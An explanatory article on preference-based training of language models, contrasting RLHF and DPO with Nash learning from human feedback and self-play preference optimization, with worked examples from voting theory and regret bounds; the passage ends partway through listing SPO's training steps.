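# Nash learning from human feedback and self-play preference optimization

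## How does preference training usually work, and what does it assume?

Nash learning from human feedback is a method for training language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for turning raw text predictors into assistants that answer questions and follow instructions. RLHF converts the judgements into a numerical score for each answer and trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. Nash learning keeps the judgements as comparisons and treats training as a game, in which a good answer is one that people would pick over the alternatives.

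*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from comparisons to two independent papers from 2011. Both inferred a machine's goal from judgements such as "this behaviour is better than that one", because a suitable numerical reward is often hard to write down. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to Atari games in 2017, researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and OpenAI later named it as the training method behind ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one of three kinds of training that now follow a model's initial training on web text. It comes after imitation of example answers and alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. It is used mainly for style, tone and other qualities that no program can verify.

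### From text predictor to policy

A language model takes a text, the prompt x, and produces a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. When the term is applied to language models, the prompt x is the situation, and the complete response y counts as a single action that ends the episode. Because the mathematics treats each prompt separately, formulas usually leave out x and write the probability of a response as π(y).

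*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early example of the full procedure, InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the text predictor GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then used about 13,000 prompts to train GPT-3 to imitate these answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model is a usable assistant and the starting point for later training. It also serves as the reference policy, μ, from which later training should not stray too far.

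For the next step, the contractors compared answers instead of writing them. The usual reason, given in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), is that people often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better than to write an expert one. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so a preference between two responses is better described by a probability than by a yes or no. Some of the disagreement is presumably carelessness, and some comes from people wanting different things.

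### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives every response y a score r(y) and sets the probability that a person prefers y to y′ at

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

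The logistic function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and adding the same constant to all scores changes nothing. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have scores 0, log 2 and log 9. The second beats the first with probability 2/3 (odds of 2 to 1), and the third beats the first with probability 9/10 (odds of 9 to 1). The third must then beat the second with probability 9/11 (odds of 9 to 2), because odds multiply along a chain under Bradley-Terry. This is a much stronger assumption than that people rank things consistently.

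The reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Developers typically start from the fine-tuned language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and minimise the average of −log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) over pairs in which a person preferred y to y′. In an experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose data they were trained on, and 70% of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other about as often.

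### Optimising the score

Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ μ), with y drawn from π.

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the number τ sets its strength. The penalty uses the KL divergence, KL(π ‖ μ) = E[log(π(y)/μ(y))], which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. Without the penalty, training would drift towards odd responses that the reward model scores highly, because that model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single response.

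This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, or in short π* ∝ μ · exp(r/τ),

where Z is the sum of μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one substitution. Writing r(y) in terms of π*(y) turns the objective into τ · log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π equals π*.

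The formula reweights the reference policy. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by log 9. With τ = 1, the higher-scoring one ends up nine times as likely; with τ = 2, three times; with τ = 0.5, eighty-one times. Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible text, so Ouyang and colleagues approached the optimum with PPO, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm. Their contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters.

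Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Solved for the score, the formula reads r(y) = τ · log(π*(y)/μ(y)) + τ · log Z, and since Bradley-Terry uses only differences of scores, the intractable Z cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs that trains the policy directly:

−log σ( τ · log[π(y)/μ(y)] − τ · log[π(y′)/μ(y′)] ), where y is the response that the person preferred.

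DPO has a weakness when preferences look certain, as they always do for a pair with a single label. Bradley-Terry can represent certainty only as an infinite difference in scores, so at DPO's optimum the losing response has probability zero, however large τ is. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the score with the win rate, which cannot exceed 1. The loss of its method, IPO, pulls the difference between log[π(y)/μ(y)] and log[π(y′)/μ(y′)] towards the finite target 1/(2τ), so the penalty still limits how far π moves from μ. If there are only two responses, equally likely at the start, and one always beats the other, IPO gives the winner a probability of 62% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1.

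### Where a single score fails

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identify two assumptions in the standard procedure. The first is that the reward model remains accurate on the new responses that the policy produces during training. DPO avoids this assumption because it has no reward model. The second is that scores for individual responses can replace comparisons between them. DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model for this as much as the standard procedure does. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) still describes Bradley-Terry as the common choice.

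Scores cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose people usually prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Under Bradley-Terry, a response is preferred more than half the time only if its score is higher, so r(a) > r(b), r(b) > r(c) and r(c) > r(a), which would make r(a) greater than itself. More data or computing power cannot fix this, and the same argument applies to any other formula in which the response with the higher score is preferred more than half the time.

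One might reply that sensible people do not have circular preferences. But a reward model learns from a population, and Munos and colleagues show with three raters that a population can be circular when none of its members is:

| Rater | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | a | b |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | a | b | c |

Each of the three raters has a consistent ranking of a, b and c. Raters 1 and 3 put a above b, raters 2 and 3 put b above c, and raters 1 and 2 put c above a. A rater picked at random therefore prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each with probability 2/3. In voting theory, this pattern is called Condorcet's paradox. The example shows that such cycles are possible, but not how often they occur in real preference data.

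Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the training data, even when its predictions for individual pairs are wrong. If a, b and c appear equally often, these raters prefer each one half the time on average, so all three get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Training on those scores would leave the reference policy unchanged. If a instead makes up half of the responses in the data, and b and c a quarter each, the average win rate of c, which beats a, rises to 54%, and that of b falls to 46%. So c gets the highest score, even though the raters' preferences are the same. If developers trained the policy towards c and gathered new comparisons from it, b would then get the highest score, because b beats c.

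Even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly, the policy with the highest average score can lose to another policy in head-to-head comparisons. Take the scores 0, log 2 and log 9 again, and suppose some constraint forces a policy to use the worst response twice as often as the best. The highest average score is then 0.73, from mixing the worst and the best two to one. Always giving the middle response scores only 0.69, but it beats that mixture in 50 comparisons out of 99. The margin is tiny and the constraint is contrived, although Munos and colleagues note that a strong KL penalty can impose a softer constraint of this kind. Without a constraint, always giving the best response earns the highest average score and also beats every other policy.

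### Comparing pairs directly

The alternative is to model the comparison itself. A preference model takes a prompt and two responses and returns P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a language model prompted to choose between two answers and refining it on human comparisons. They require only that the function be antisymmetric:

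P(y ≻ y′) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y).

Swapping the two responses must swap their probabilities, so a response compared with itself has a probability of exactly 1/2. This condition allows cycles, so a preference model can represent the three raters' 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3 exactly. With unlimited data, its best fit for any pair is the share of people who prefer y, whichever policy supplied the pairs. When data is limited, the model will be more reliable on the kinds of response that are common in its training data.

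This flexibility has a price, which is that there is no longer a score to maximise. How good a response is now depends on what it is up against, and IPO deals with that by fixing the opposition in advance, as the responses in the data set. Nash learning lets the opposition vary. Two players each choose a policy, π and π′, each policy produces a response to the same prompt, and the preference model decides how likely each is to win. The first player's payoff is the win rate P(π ≻ π′), averaged over prompts and responses, and the second player's is 1 − P(π ≻ π′). Training looks for the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

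max over π of the min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

A solution is a Nash policy, one that wins at least half the time against every other policy.

The solution concept predates its use on language models. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues call it the "von Neumann winner" and mention it as the standard substitute for a best policy in older work on learning from comparisons, where labels arrive during training rather than in a fixed batch. Wang, Liu and Jin studied such equilibria for reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2023. In December of that year, Munos and colleagues, then mostly at Google DeepMind, introduced the name Nash learning from human feedback, proposed an algorithm, and tested it on text summarisation. In 2024, Swamy and colleagues posed the same game for robotic and game-playing tasks, and Wu, Sun and colleagues developed a version for fine-tuning large language models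 in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*.

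## What is a Nash policy, and what does it guarantee?

A Nash policy is one with the highest possible worst-case win rate. A policy π does worst when the opponent knows π and replies with the policy π′ most likely to beat it. In the earlier example, three raters together prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each with probability 2/3. A policy that always answers a wins only a third of its comparisons against an opponent who always answers c, and a policy that always answers b or always answers c can be beaten just as often. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time does better. Against an opponent who always answers a, it wins (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2 of comparisons. The result is the same against b and against c, so no opponent can reduce its win rate below one half.

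### Why a solution exists

No policy can promise more than one half, because the opponent can copy it, and two copies of the same policy each win half the time. The harder part is to show that some policy reaches one half. Suppose the opponent had to commit first. The other player could then do the copying, and would be sure of at least one half. In symbols,

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ≤ 1/2 ≤ min over π′ of max over π of P(π ≻ π′).

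Von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) states that the two outer quantities are equal if each player can choose any probability distribution over a finite set of options and the payoff is an average over their draws. These conditions hold here as long as responses have a maximum length. Both quantities therefore equal 1/2, so some policy π* satisfies P(π* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 for every π′.

An opponent facing π* can do no better than to play π* too. Any other policy π wins with probability P(π ≻ π*) = 1 − P(π* ≻ π), which is at most 1/2, and copying π* already yields 1/2. When both sides play π*, neither can gain by switching alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove that a symmetric solution exists for any compact, convex set of policies, where convex means that any mixture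 of two allowed policies is also allowed. This symmetry later lets them train a single policy against itself. The policies that a neural network of fixed size can represent need not form a convex set, so for real models, training may only approximate the ideal that the theorem describes.

If the policy can respond to each prompt independently, the guarantee holds on every prompt, not just on average. If π* lost on one prompt, an opponent could play the winning response there, copy π* on all the others, and win overall. The guarantee still averages over raters, so some people may dislike most of what the policy produces. It also only compares policies with each other, so if every available response is poor, the Nash policy is poor too. There may be more than one Nash policy. For example, if raters are indifferent between all responses, every policy is a Nash policy. Munos and colleagues obtain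 a unique solution by adding a KL penalty for each player.

### The same idea in voting theory

Voting theorists had studied this solution for decades before anyone applied it to language models. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, trace it to Kreweras, who in 1965 proposed a version that considers only which option wins each majority vote. In 1984, Fishburn proposed the general version, now known as maximal lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over options, and it is maximal if voters on balance prefer no other lottery to it. Fishburn's game uses the majority margin, which is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. Dividing the margin by the number of voters gives 2P(x ≻ y) − 1, so Fishburn's game is the preference game on a different scale.

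The name "von Neumann winner" comes from a 2015 paper by Dudík and colleagues on duelling bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one won. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) later proposed maximal lotteries, among other voting rules, for comparing AI agents. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues made the link between maximal lotteries and Nash learning explicit, proving that the two coincide even if some raters are indifferent between responses, provided those raters choose at random. Indifferent raters who habitually pick the first answer would break this assumption, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend randomising the order.

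The main theoretical argument for maximal lotteries is a uniqueness theorem. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proved that no other rule satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency, and Brandl and Brandt later adapted the proof to the standard setting with a finite number of voters. Population-consistency requires that if two groups would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it when combined. Composition-consistency concerns near-duplicates, which every voter ranks next to each other. Adding a near-duplicate must leave the probabilities of unrelated options unchanged, and near-duplicates must divide their probability as they would if they were the only options. This matters for language models because almost any answer has many paraphrases. The theorem assumes that voters have strict rankings and that the supply of possible options is unlimited,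 along with milder requirements such as continuity. Under the same requirements, no rule that avoids lotteries can satisfy both conditions.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* presents the theorem as one way to settle an eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Borda wanted to elect the candidate with the most points, where each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below. Condorcet wanted to elect the candidate who beats every rival head to head. Reward models are closer to Borda's method because they rank responses by average win rate, which is proportional to the Borda score if all responses are equally common in the training data.

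Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the conflict with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. A colour earns a point each time someone ranks it above another colour, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, and a reward model favours red. But three of the five people prefer blue to either of the other colours, so the Nash policy always answers blue. If green were removed from the list, blue would also win on points, by 3 to 2.

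To test this, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 2,048 simulated comparisons by such people. PPO with a reward model learned to answer red almost every time, while SPO, Swamy and colleagues' algorithm, learned to answer blue. When green was not an option, both learned to answer blue. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, SPO gave each colour about a third of the time and PPO settled on one of them. The experiment used a single prompt and one-word answers, so it confirms the theory only in a toy case. It does not measure how often real preference data contain such conflicts.

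It is also debatable whether blue is the better answer. Two of the five people rank blue last, while nobody ranks red last. Someone looking for a compromise might defend the choice of red, though Maura-Rivero and colleagues call it counterintuitive.

### A worked example

Munos and colleagues give an example in which preferences are almost balanced. The population has three types of people, each with one firm opinion. Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂. On every other pair, they choose at random. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and types 2 and 3 make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. With ε = 0.1, the win rates are:

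| Response | Against y₁ | Against y₂ | Against y₃ | Average | Nash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.500 | 0.383 | 0.692 | 0.525 | 0.383 |
| y₂ | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.308 | 0.475 | 0.383 |
| y₃ | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.233 |

Every response that a Nash policy uses must win exactly half the time against that policy. In a cycle of three, this makes the probability of each response proportional to how lopsided the contest between the other two is. The contest between y₁ and y₂ is 0.117 away from an even split, and the other two contests are 0.192 away. These three numbers add up to 0.5, so y₃ gets 0.117/0.5 = 0.233, and y₁ and y₂ get 0.192/0.5 = 0.383 each. The row for y₁ confirms it:

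0.383 × 0.500 + 0.383 × 0.383 + 0.233 × 0.692 = 0.500.

A reward model trained on equal numbers of each response gives y₁ the highest score, because its average win rate is 0.525. Maximising that score without a penalty produces a policy that always answers y₁, although 62% of people prefer y₂ to it. If ε is −0.1 instead, y₁ and y₂ swap average win rates, and the policy always answers y₂. This switch happens whenever ε changes sign, however close to zero it is, so a tiny change in who the raters are can replace one answer entirely with another. The Nash probabilities, which are 1/3 + ε/2 for y₁ and y₂ and 1/3 − ε for y₃, change only slightly when ε does.

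Munos and colleagues consider the Nash policy better aligned with the diversity of preferences here, because it gives substantial probability to each type's favourite answer. The probabilities are those that make the policy hard to beat, so an answer favoured by fewer people can get a higher probability. People of type 1, who favour y₂, are 23% of the population, but y₂ gets 38%, while people of type 3, who favour y₃, are 38% of the population, and y₃ gets 23%.

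### When one response beats all others

In voting theory, a Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every rival head to head. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, define a Condorcet winning response as one that a majority prefers to each of the others. They prove that if no two responses tie, a deterministic Nash policy exists exactly when there is such a response, and that this policy is then the only Nash policy.

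If y beats every other response, always answering y wins more than half the time against any policy that sometimes gives another response, so no other policy can be a Nash policy. Conversely, always answering y is a Nash policy only if no response beats y. If there are no ties, y must then beat every other response.

If one response beats every other, the Nash policy always gives that response, even when the others form a cycle. In one example, the first three of four responses form a cycle, but the fourth beats them with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth. If no response beats all others, the Nash policy gives only responses in the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside the group. It may never give some members of that set. Liu and colleagues describe a case with four responses in a cycle where the only Nash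 policy gives three of them a third of the time each and never gives the fourth.

If Bradley-Terry holds and nothing constrains the policy, reward maximisation and Nash learning choose the same deterministic policy. Under a constraint, they can choose different ones. In the earlier example with scores 0, log 2 and log 9, the policy had to use the worst response twice as often as the best. Mixing those two earned a higher average score than always giving the middle response, but lost to it in direct comparison.

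The two criteria disagree because win rate limits how much a large lead can count. The best response scores 1.50 above the middle one, and the worst scores 0.69 below it. The worst appears twice as often in the mixture, so its deficit counts as 1.39, and the mixture has the higher average score. In win rate against the middle response, the best response is only 0.318 above an even split, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The worst is 0.167 below, or 0.333 when doubled, so the mixture narrowly loses. Every policy that satisfies the constraint combines this mixture with the middle response, so the Nash policy of the constrained game always gives the middle response.

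### How often is there no overall winner?

Liu and colleagues argue that overall winners are uncommon. In their model, every response has a positive weight, and each labeller builds a random ranking of all responses from the top down, choosing each next response from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose a fixed panel of at least three labellers decides each pair by majority, and the weights stay within fixed bounds. As the number of responses n grows, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. The probability of an overall winner shrinks roughly as 1/√n for three labellers and almost as fast as 1/n for a large panel. The researchers conclude that reward models will generally fail to represent preferences and that Nash learning will generally spread probability over several responses.

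This conclusion depends heavily on the size of the panel. In their model, a random labeller follows the Bradley-Terry formula, preferring one response to another with a probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. A preference model that learned the probabilities of the whole population would have no cycles, and the response with the largest weight would win overall. The cycles appear because a few labellers are a noisy sample of the population. The bounds on the weights also exclude responses so bad that nearly everyone rejects them, which a language model can easily produce. A simulation with three responses may be more informative. Liu and colleagues randomly picked the share of the population that held each of the six possible rankings, and about 6% of the resulting populations had cyclic preferences.

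### Does the payoff have to be the win rate?

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the payoff P(y ≻ y′) with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) for an arbitrary function Ψ and ask which properties survive. Again assuming no ties, they prove that the game always selects an overall winner, when there is one, if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2.

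The function does not have to be increasing. A learned preference model can be seen as a distorted version of the true preferences, so by this result it may get every margin wrong and still lead to the right response, as long as it picks the majority's preferred response in each pair and assigns probability 1/2 when a response is compared with itself.

Staying within the Smith set also requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) if Ψ is continuous at 1/2. For a preference model, this means that swapping the two responses swaps their probabilities. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use, including that of Munos and colleagues, do not guarantee this. The win rate itself meets both requirements, and so does its log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), which equals the difference in scores when Bradley-Terry holds.

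### Strength of preference

Insensitivity to margins helps when the preference model is inaccurate, but it is also a drawback. The Nash policy treats a response that beats every rival 51% of the time the same as one that beats them 99% of the time, and neither figure measures how much people care. Suppose 51% of people value response a at 0.5 and response b at 0, while the other 49% value a at 0 and b at 1. The average value of b is 0.49, almost twice a's 0.255. If people always pick the response they value more, a wins 51% of comparisons and the Nash policy never gives b.

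Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give a partial reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each person has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β sets how consistently choices follow utilities. Bradley-Terry then holds for each person but not necessarily for the population. People who care little choose less consistently, so comparisons contain some information about how strong preferences are. In the example, if β = 2, the 51% pick a only 73% of the time, the 49% pick b 88% of the time, and b wins 57% of comparisons. If β = 10, both groups are almost perfectly consistent, and a wins 50.7% of comparisons.

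They measure the loss by *distortion*, the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over populations. Some loss is unavoidable. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For β = 5, this bound is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average utility. Nash learning matches the bound. Without a limit on the KL divergence from a reference policy, RLHF has a distortion of at least about β, roughly twice that of Nash learning. With such a limit, distortion remains about β/2 under Nash learning but can grow exponentially with β under RLHF. DPO does no better than RLHF in this analysis.

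This is the best available answer to the objection, because any method that sees only comparisons faces the same limit. But it concerns worst cases with unlimited comparisons and a single prompt, and it assumes the same β for everyone. A group that answers more decisively without caring more would have too much influence. The results also do not rule out RLHF doing as well or better on a typical population.

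### Majorities and minorities

A policy can have high average utility and still ignore a minority. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the Nash policy always gives that response. If the same 49% are in the minority on every prompt, they never get the answer they prefer. Liu and colleagues say Nash learning preserves minority preferences, but their theorem supports this only for prompts without an overall winner.

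One alternative is *preference matching*, which under Bradley-Terry asks for a policy with π(y) proportional to exp(r(y)). If one of two responses is preferred 51% of the time, the policy should produce it 51% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff meeting three conditions makes the target the unique Nash policy for every possible target. The conditions are that the payoff between two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, that the payoff of any response against itself is a constant, and that neither the function nor the constant depends on the number of possible responses. The last condition is essential, since they give a payoff that works if the designer knows the number of responses. For a language model, that number is astronomically large and unknown in practice.

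Random dictatorship, a simpler proportional rule from voting theory, picks one voter at random and selects that voter's favourite option. According to Brandl and Brandt, it satisfies population-consistency, and adding near-duplicates does not change the probabilities of other options. But it can fail to select an option that beats all others. Brandl and Brandt show that maximal lotteries are essentially the only rule that has these two properties and always selects such an option.

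Which of these matters more depends on the prompt. If 10% of raters favour a wrong answer to a factual question, a proportional policy gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time, and few people would want that. The case for proportionality is much stronger on a question of taste or politics.

In practice, training usually includes a KL penalty, which keeps some probability on the less popular response. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and the penalty strength τ is 0.25, a response that 51% of people prefer gets a probability of 51%, and one that 90% prefer gets 83%. These probabilities are close to the shares of people who prefer each response only because the reference policy favours neither. If it had strongly favoured one, the penalty would have preserved that bias regardless of the raters' preferences.

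## Why can one policy play both sides of the game?

The traditional way to find a Nash policy is to have two players learn by playing each other. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes a version for games small enough to write as a table of payoffs. For each option, each player keeps a running total of how much more it would have won by choosing it. The player then picks options in proportion to these totals, ignoring negative ones. Each player also averages all the policies it has played, and as they keep playing, the two averages approach an equilibrium.

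Using a separate policy for each side of the game would mean training two language models at once, which takes about twice the memory. Training can also become unstable, because each model faces an opponent that keeps changing in response to it. Swamy and colleagues showed that a single policy can instead be trained against itself, using an algorithm called Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), and keep the theoretical guarantee of the two-player method.

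### Learning without regret

That guarantee depends on *regret*, which is the difference between what the best fixed choice in hindsight would have won and what the player won. In the three raters' cycle, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with probability 2/3. If an opponent answers a 50 times, b 30 times and c 20 times, always answering c would win 53.3 of the 100 comparisons on average, compared with 51.7 for a and 45 for b. A player who won 50 therefore has a regret of 3.3.

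A learning rule is *no-regret* if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, however the opponent plays. One such rule is the multiplicative weights update, also known as Hedge, which Freund and Schapire analysed in 1997. In SPO it takes the form

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

Each response's probability grows or shrinks according to how often the response beats the current policy, and the step size η controls how fast. If the policy gives response a half the time and responses b and c a quarter of the time each, then c has the highest win rate against this mixture and b the lowest, as before. With η = 1, one update leaves a at 50%, lowers b to 24% and raises c to 26%.

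SPO recalculates the win rates after every update, unlike a fixed reward model, so c loses its advantage once the policy answers c often enough for b to do well. Swamy and colleagues describe this as a reward model that depends on the policy. They suggest that ordinary RLHF or DPO might also find the Nash policy on average if developers collected new comparisons from the current policy and refitted the scores often enough.

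RLHF with a fixed reward model may not recover the Nash policy at any penalty strength. In one example, a beats b 70% of the time, b always beats c, and c always beats a. The Nash policy gives a and b with probability 5/12 each, and c with probability 1/6. If all three are equally common in the training data, a, b and c have average win rates of 40%, 60% and 50%, so a reward model ranks b first, c second and a last. If the reference policy also gives all three equally often, RLHF always makes c more likely than a, but the Nash policy makes a more likely than c.

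### From two players to one

We can see why the second player is unnecessary by considering two players who start with the same policy, use the same learning rule, and have policies π_t and π′_t in round t. The first player learns from P(y ≻ π′_t), the rate at which each response y would beat the second player. The second player wins whenever the first loses, so it learns from 1 − P(π_t ≻ y), which equals P(y ≻ π_t) by antisymmetry.

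If the two players have the same policy in round t, each response has the same win rate for both of them. They apply the same learning rule to the same policy and win rates, so they also have the same policy in round t + 1. Since they start with the same policy, by induction they have the same policy in every round. A developer can therefore keep one policy and use it for both players. If the learning rule involves chance, the argument still holds as long as both players use the same random numbers.

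In terms of losses, SPO gives the learner the following function in each round:

ℓ_t(π) = −P(π ≻ π_t).

The opponent π_t is a fixed copy of the current policy. Each round trains the policy to beat this copy, then replaces the copy with the updated policy.

One policy can play both sides only if the preference model is antisymmetric. If the model tends to favour whichever response comes first, the two players have different win rates and their policies diverge. A simple fix is to query the model in both orders and average P(y ≻ y′) with 1 − P(y′ ≻ y), which makes the result antisymmetric by construction.

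### How close the average policy gets

The guarantee applies to the average policy, π̄, rather than to the latest one, which may keep circling the equilibrium. Sampling a response from π̄ means picking one of the T policies at random and using it to generate the whole response. This differs from averaging the models' weights or next-token probabilities, and it requires storing all T policies.

The regret of SPO after T rounds is

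Reg(T) = max over π of Σ_t [P(π ≻ π_t) − P(π_t ≻ π_t)].

A policy beats itself exactly half the time, so the second term is always 1/2. The average of P(π ≻ π_t) over all rounds is just P(π ≻ π̄), because π̄ plays each π_t equally often. Dividing by T gives

Reg(T)/T = max over π of P(π ≻ π̄) − 1/2.

Average regret therefore equals the amount by which the best opponent's win rate against the average policy exceeds one half. The duality gap counts this advantage once for each player, so it equals 2·Reg(T)/T. This makes π̄ what Swamy and colleagues call a 2·Reg(T)/T-approximate minimax winner. The argument holds for any no-regret algorithm, not just multiplicative weights, and the faster average regret falls, the faster the average policy converges to the Nash policy.

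For multiplicative weights with n possible responses, a uniform starting policy and a well-chosen step size, the standard bound is Reg(T) ≤ √(T · ln n / 2). With three responses, this means no opponent can beat the average policy more than 52.3% of the time after 1,000 rounds, or 50.7% after 10,000. Ten times as many rounds cut the possible advantage over 50% to about a third.

The bound depends on the number of possible responses, n, only through ln n, but even ln n is large for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, it is about 1,080, and the bound requires about 5.4 million rounds to bring the best opponent's win rate down to 51%. Starting from a good fine-tuned model reduces these worst-case figures, because the bound then depends on how unlikely that model was to produce the best opponent's response. Even so, the theorem guarantees little for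 a training run with a few hundred updates. It also assumes exact updates, which would require knowing the win rate of every possible response.

### Faster learning when one response is clearly best

Regret usually grows like √T, but Swamy and colleagues prove that it grows much more slowly when there is a clear winner. Their result requires that one response, w, beats every other with probability at least 1/2 + δ, and that none of the others beats another with probability greater than 1/2 + δ.

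Against opponents other than w, w does at least as well as any other response b, because its margins are at least as large. Against w itself, w wins half the time and b wins at most 1/2 − δ of the time. So w's win rate against the current policy exceeds b's by at least δ · π_t(w). If all responses start out equally likely, w is always at least as likely as any other, so π_t(w) is at least 1/n. Each update then multiplies the odds of w over b by at least exp(ηδ/n), and by more as w becomes more likely. The probabilities of the other responses shrink exponentially fast, after which the policy makes almost no further mistakes. The duality gap therefore falls roughly as n/(δT), apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of as 1/√T.

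Both conditions hold if a true reward exists and the response with the higher reward always wins. They can fail under Bradley-Terry. For example, with scores of 0, log 9 and log 10, the best response beats the second-best only 52.6% of the time, while the second-best beats the worst 90% of the time. Learning is still eventually fast in this case because the odds of the highest-scoring response increase in every round. They increase because, under Bradley-Terry, that response has a higher win rate than any other response against every possible opponent.

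The theorem shows that playing a game need not be wasteful when a best answer exists. It is less useful for language models because its bound is proportional to n rather than ln n.

### Learning from sampled comparisons

Swamy and colleagues extend the guarantee to a learner that draws two responses from its current policy and receives only the preference between them. The learner uses *importance weighting* to estimate the rest of the preferences. It counts a win as +1 and a loss as −1, then divides by the probability of drawing that response. Responses that were not drawn get zero. For example, a response with a 1% probability gets +100 if it is drawn and wins, and zero the 99% of the time it is not drawn, so the estimate is correct on average.

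Two separate players would now collect different samples, and their policies would diverge. The proof avoids this by giving both players the same estimates, which are unbiased for either player because their policies are identical. The learner also gives every response a small minimum probability, so it never stops exploring. The duality gap still shrinks roughly as 1/√T. But single comparisons are very noisy, and the standard bound now grows with √n instead of √(log n).

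The theory also allows for batches, which matters when human judges cannot label new responses after every update. A developer can freeze the policy, collect a set of response pairs, have people label them all, and then update. The guarantee still holds as long as the batch size grows more slowly than √T.

### A share of wins as the reward

In practice, SPO replaces exact updates with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its unit is the *trajectory*, the full record of what an agent does in one attempt at a task. For a language model, a trajectory is one complete response. Each round has four steps:

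1. Sample k trajectories from the current policy, all for the same prompt if there is one.
2. Compare every pair with the preference model.
3. Give each trajectory a reward equal to its average win rate against the other k − 1.
4. Update the policy on these rewards with a standard algorithm such as PPO.

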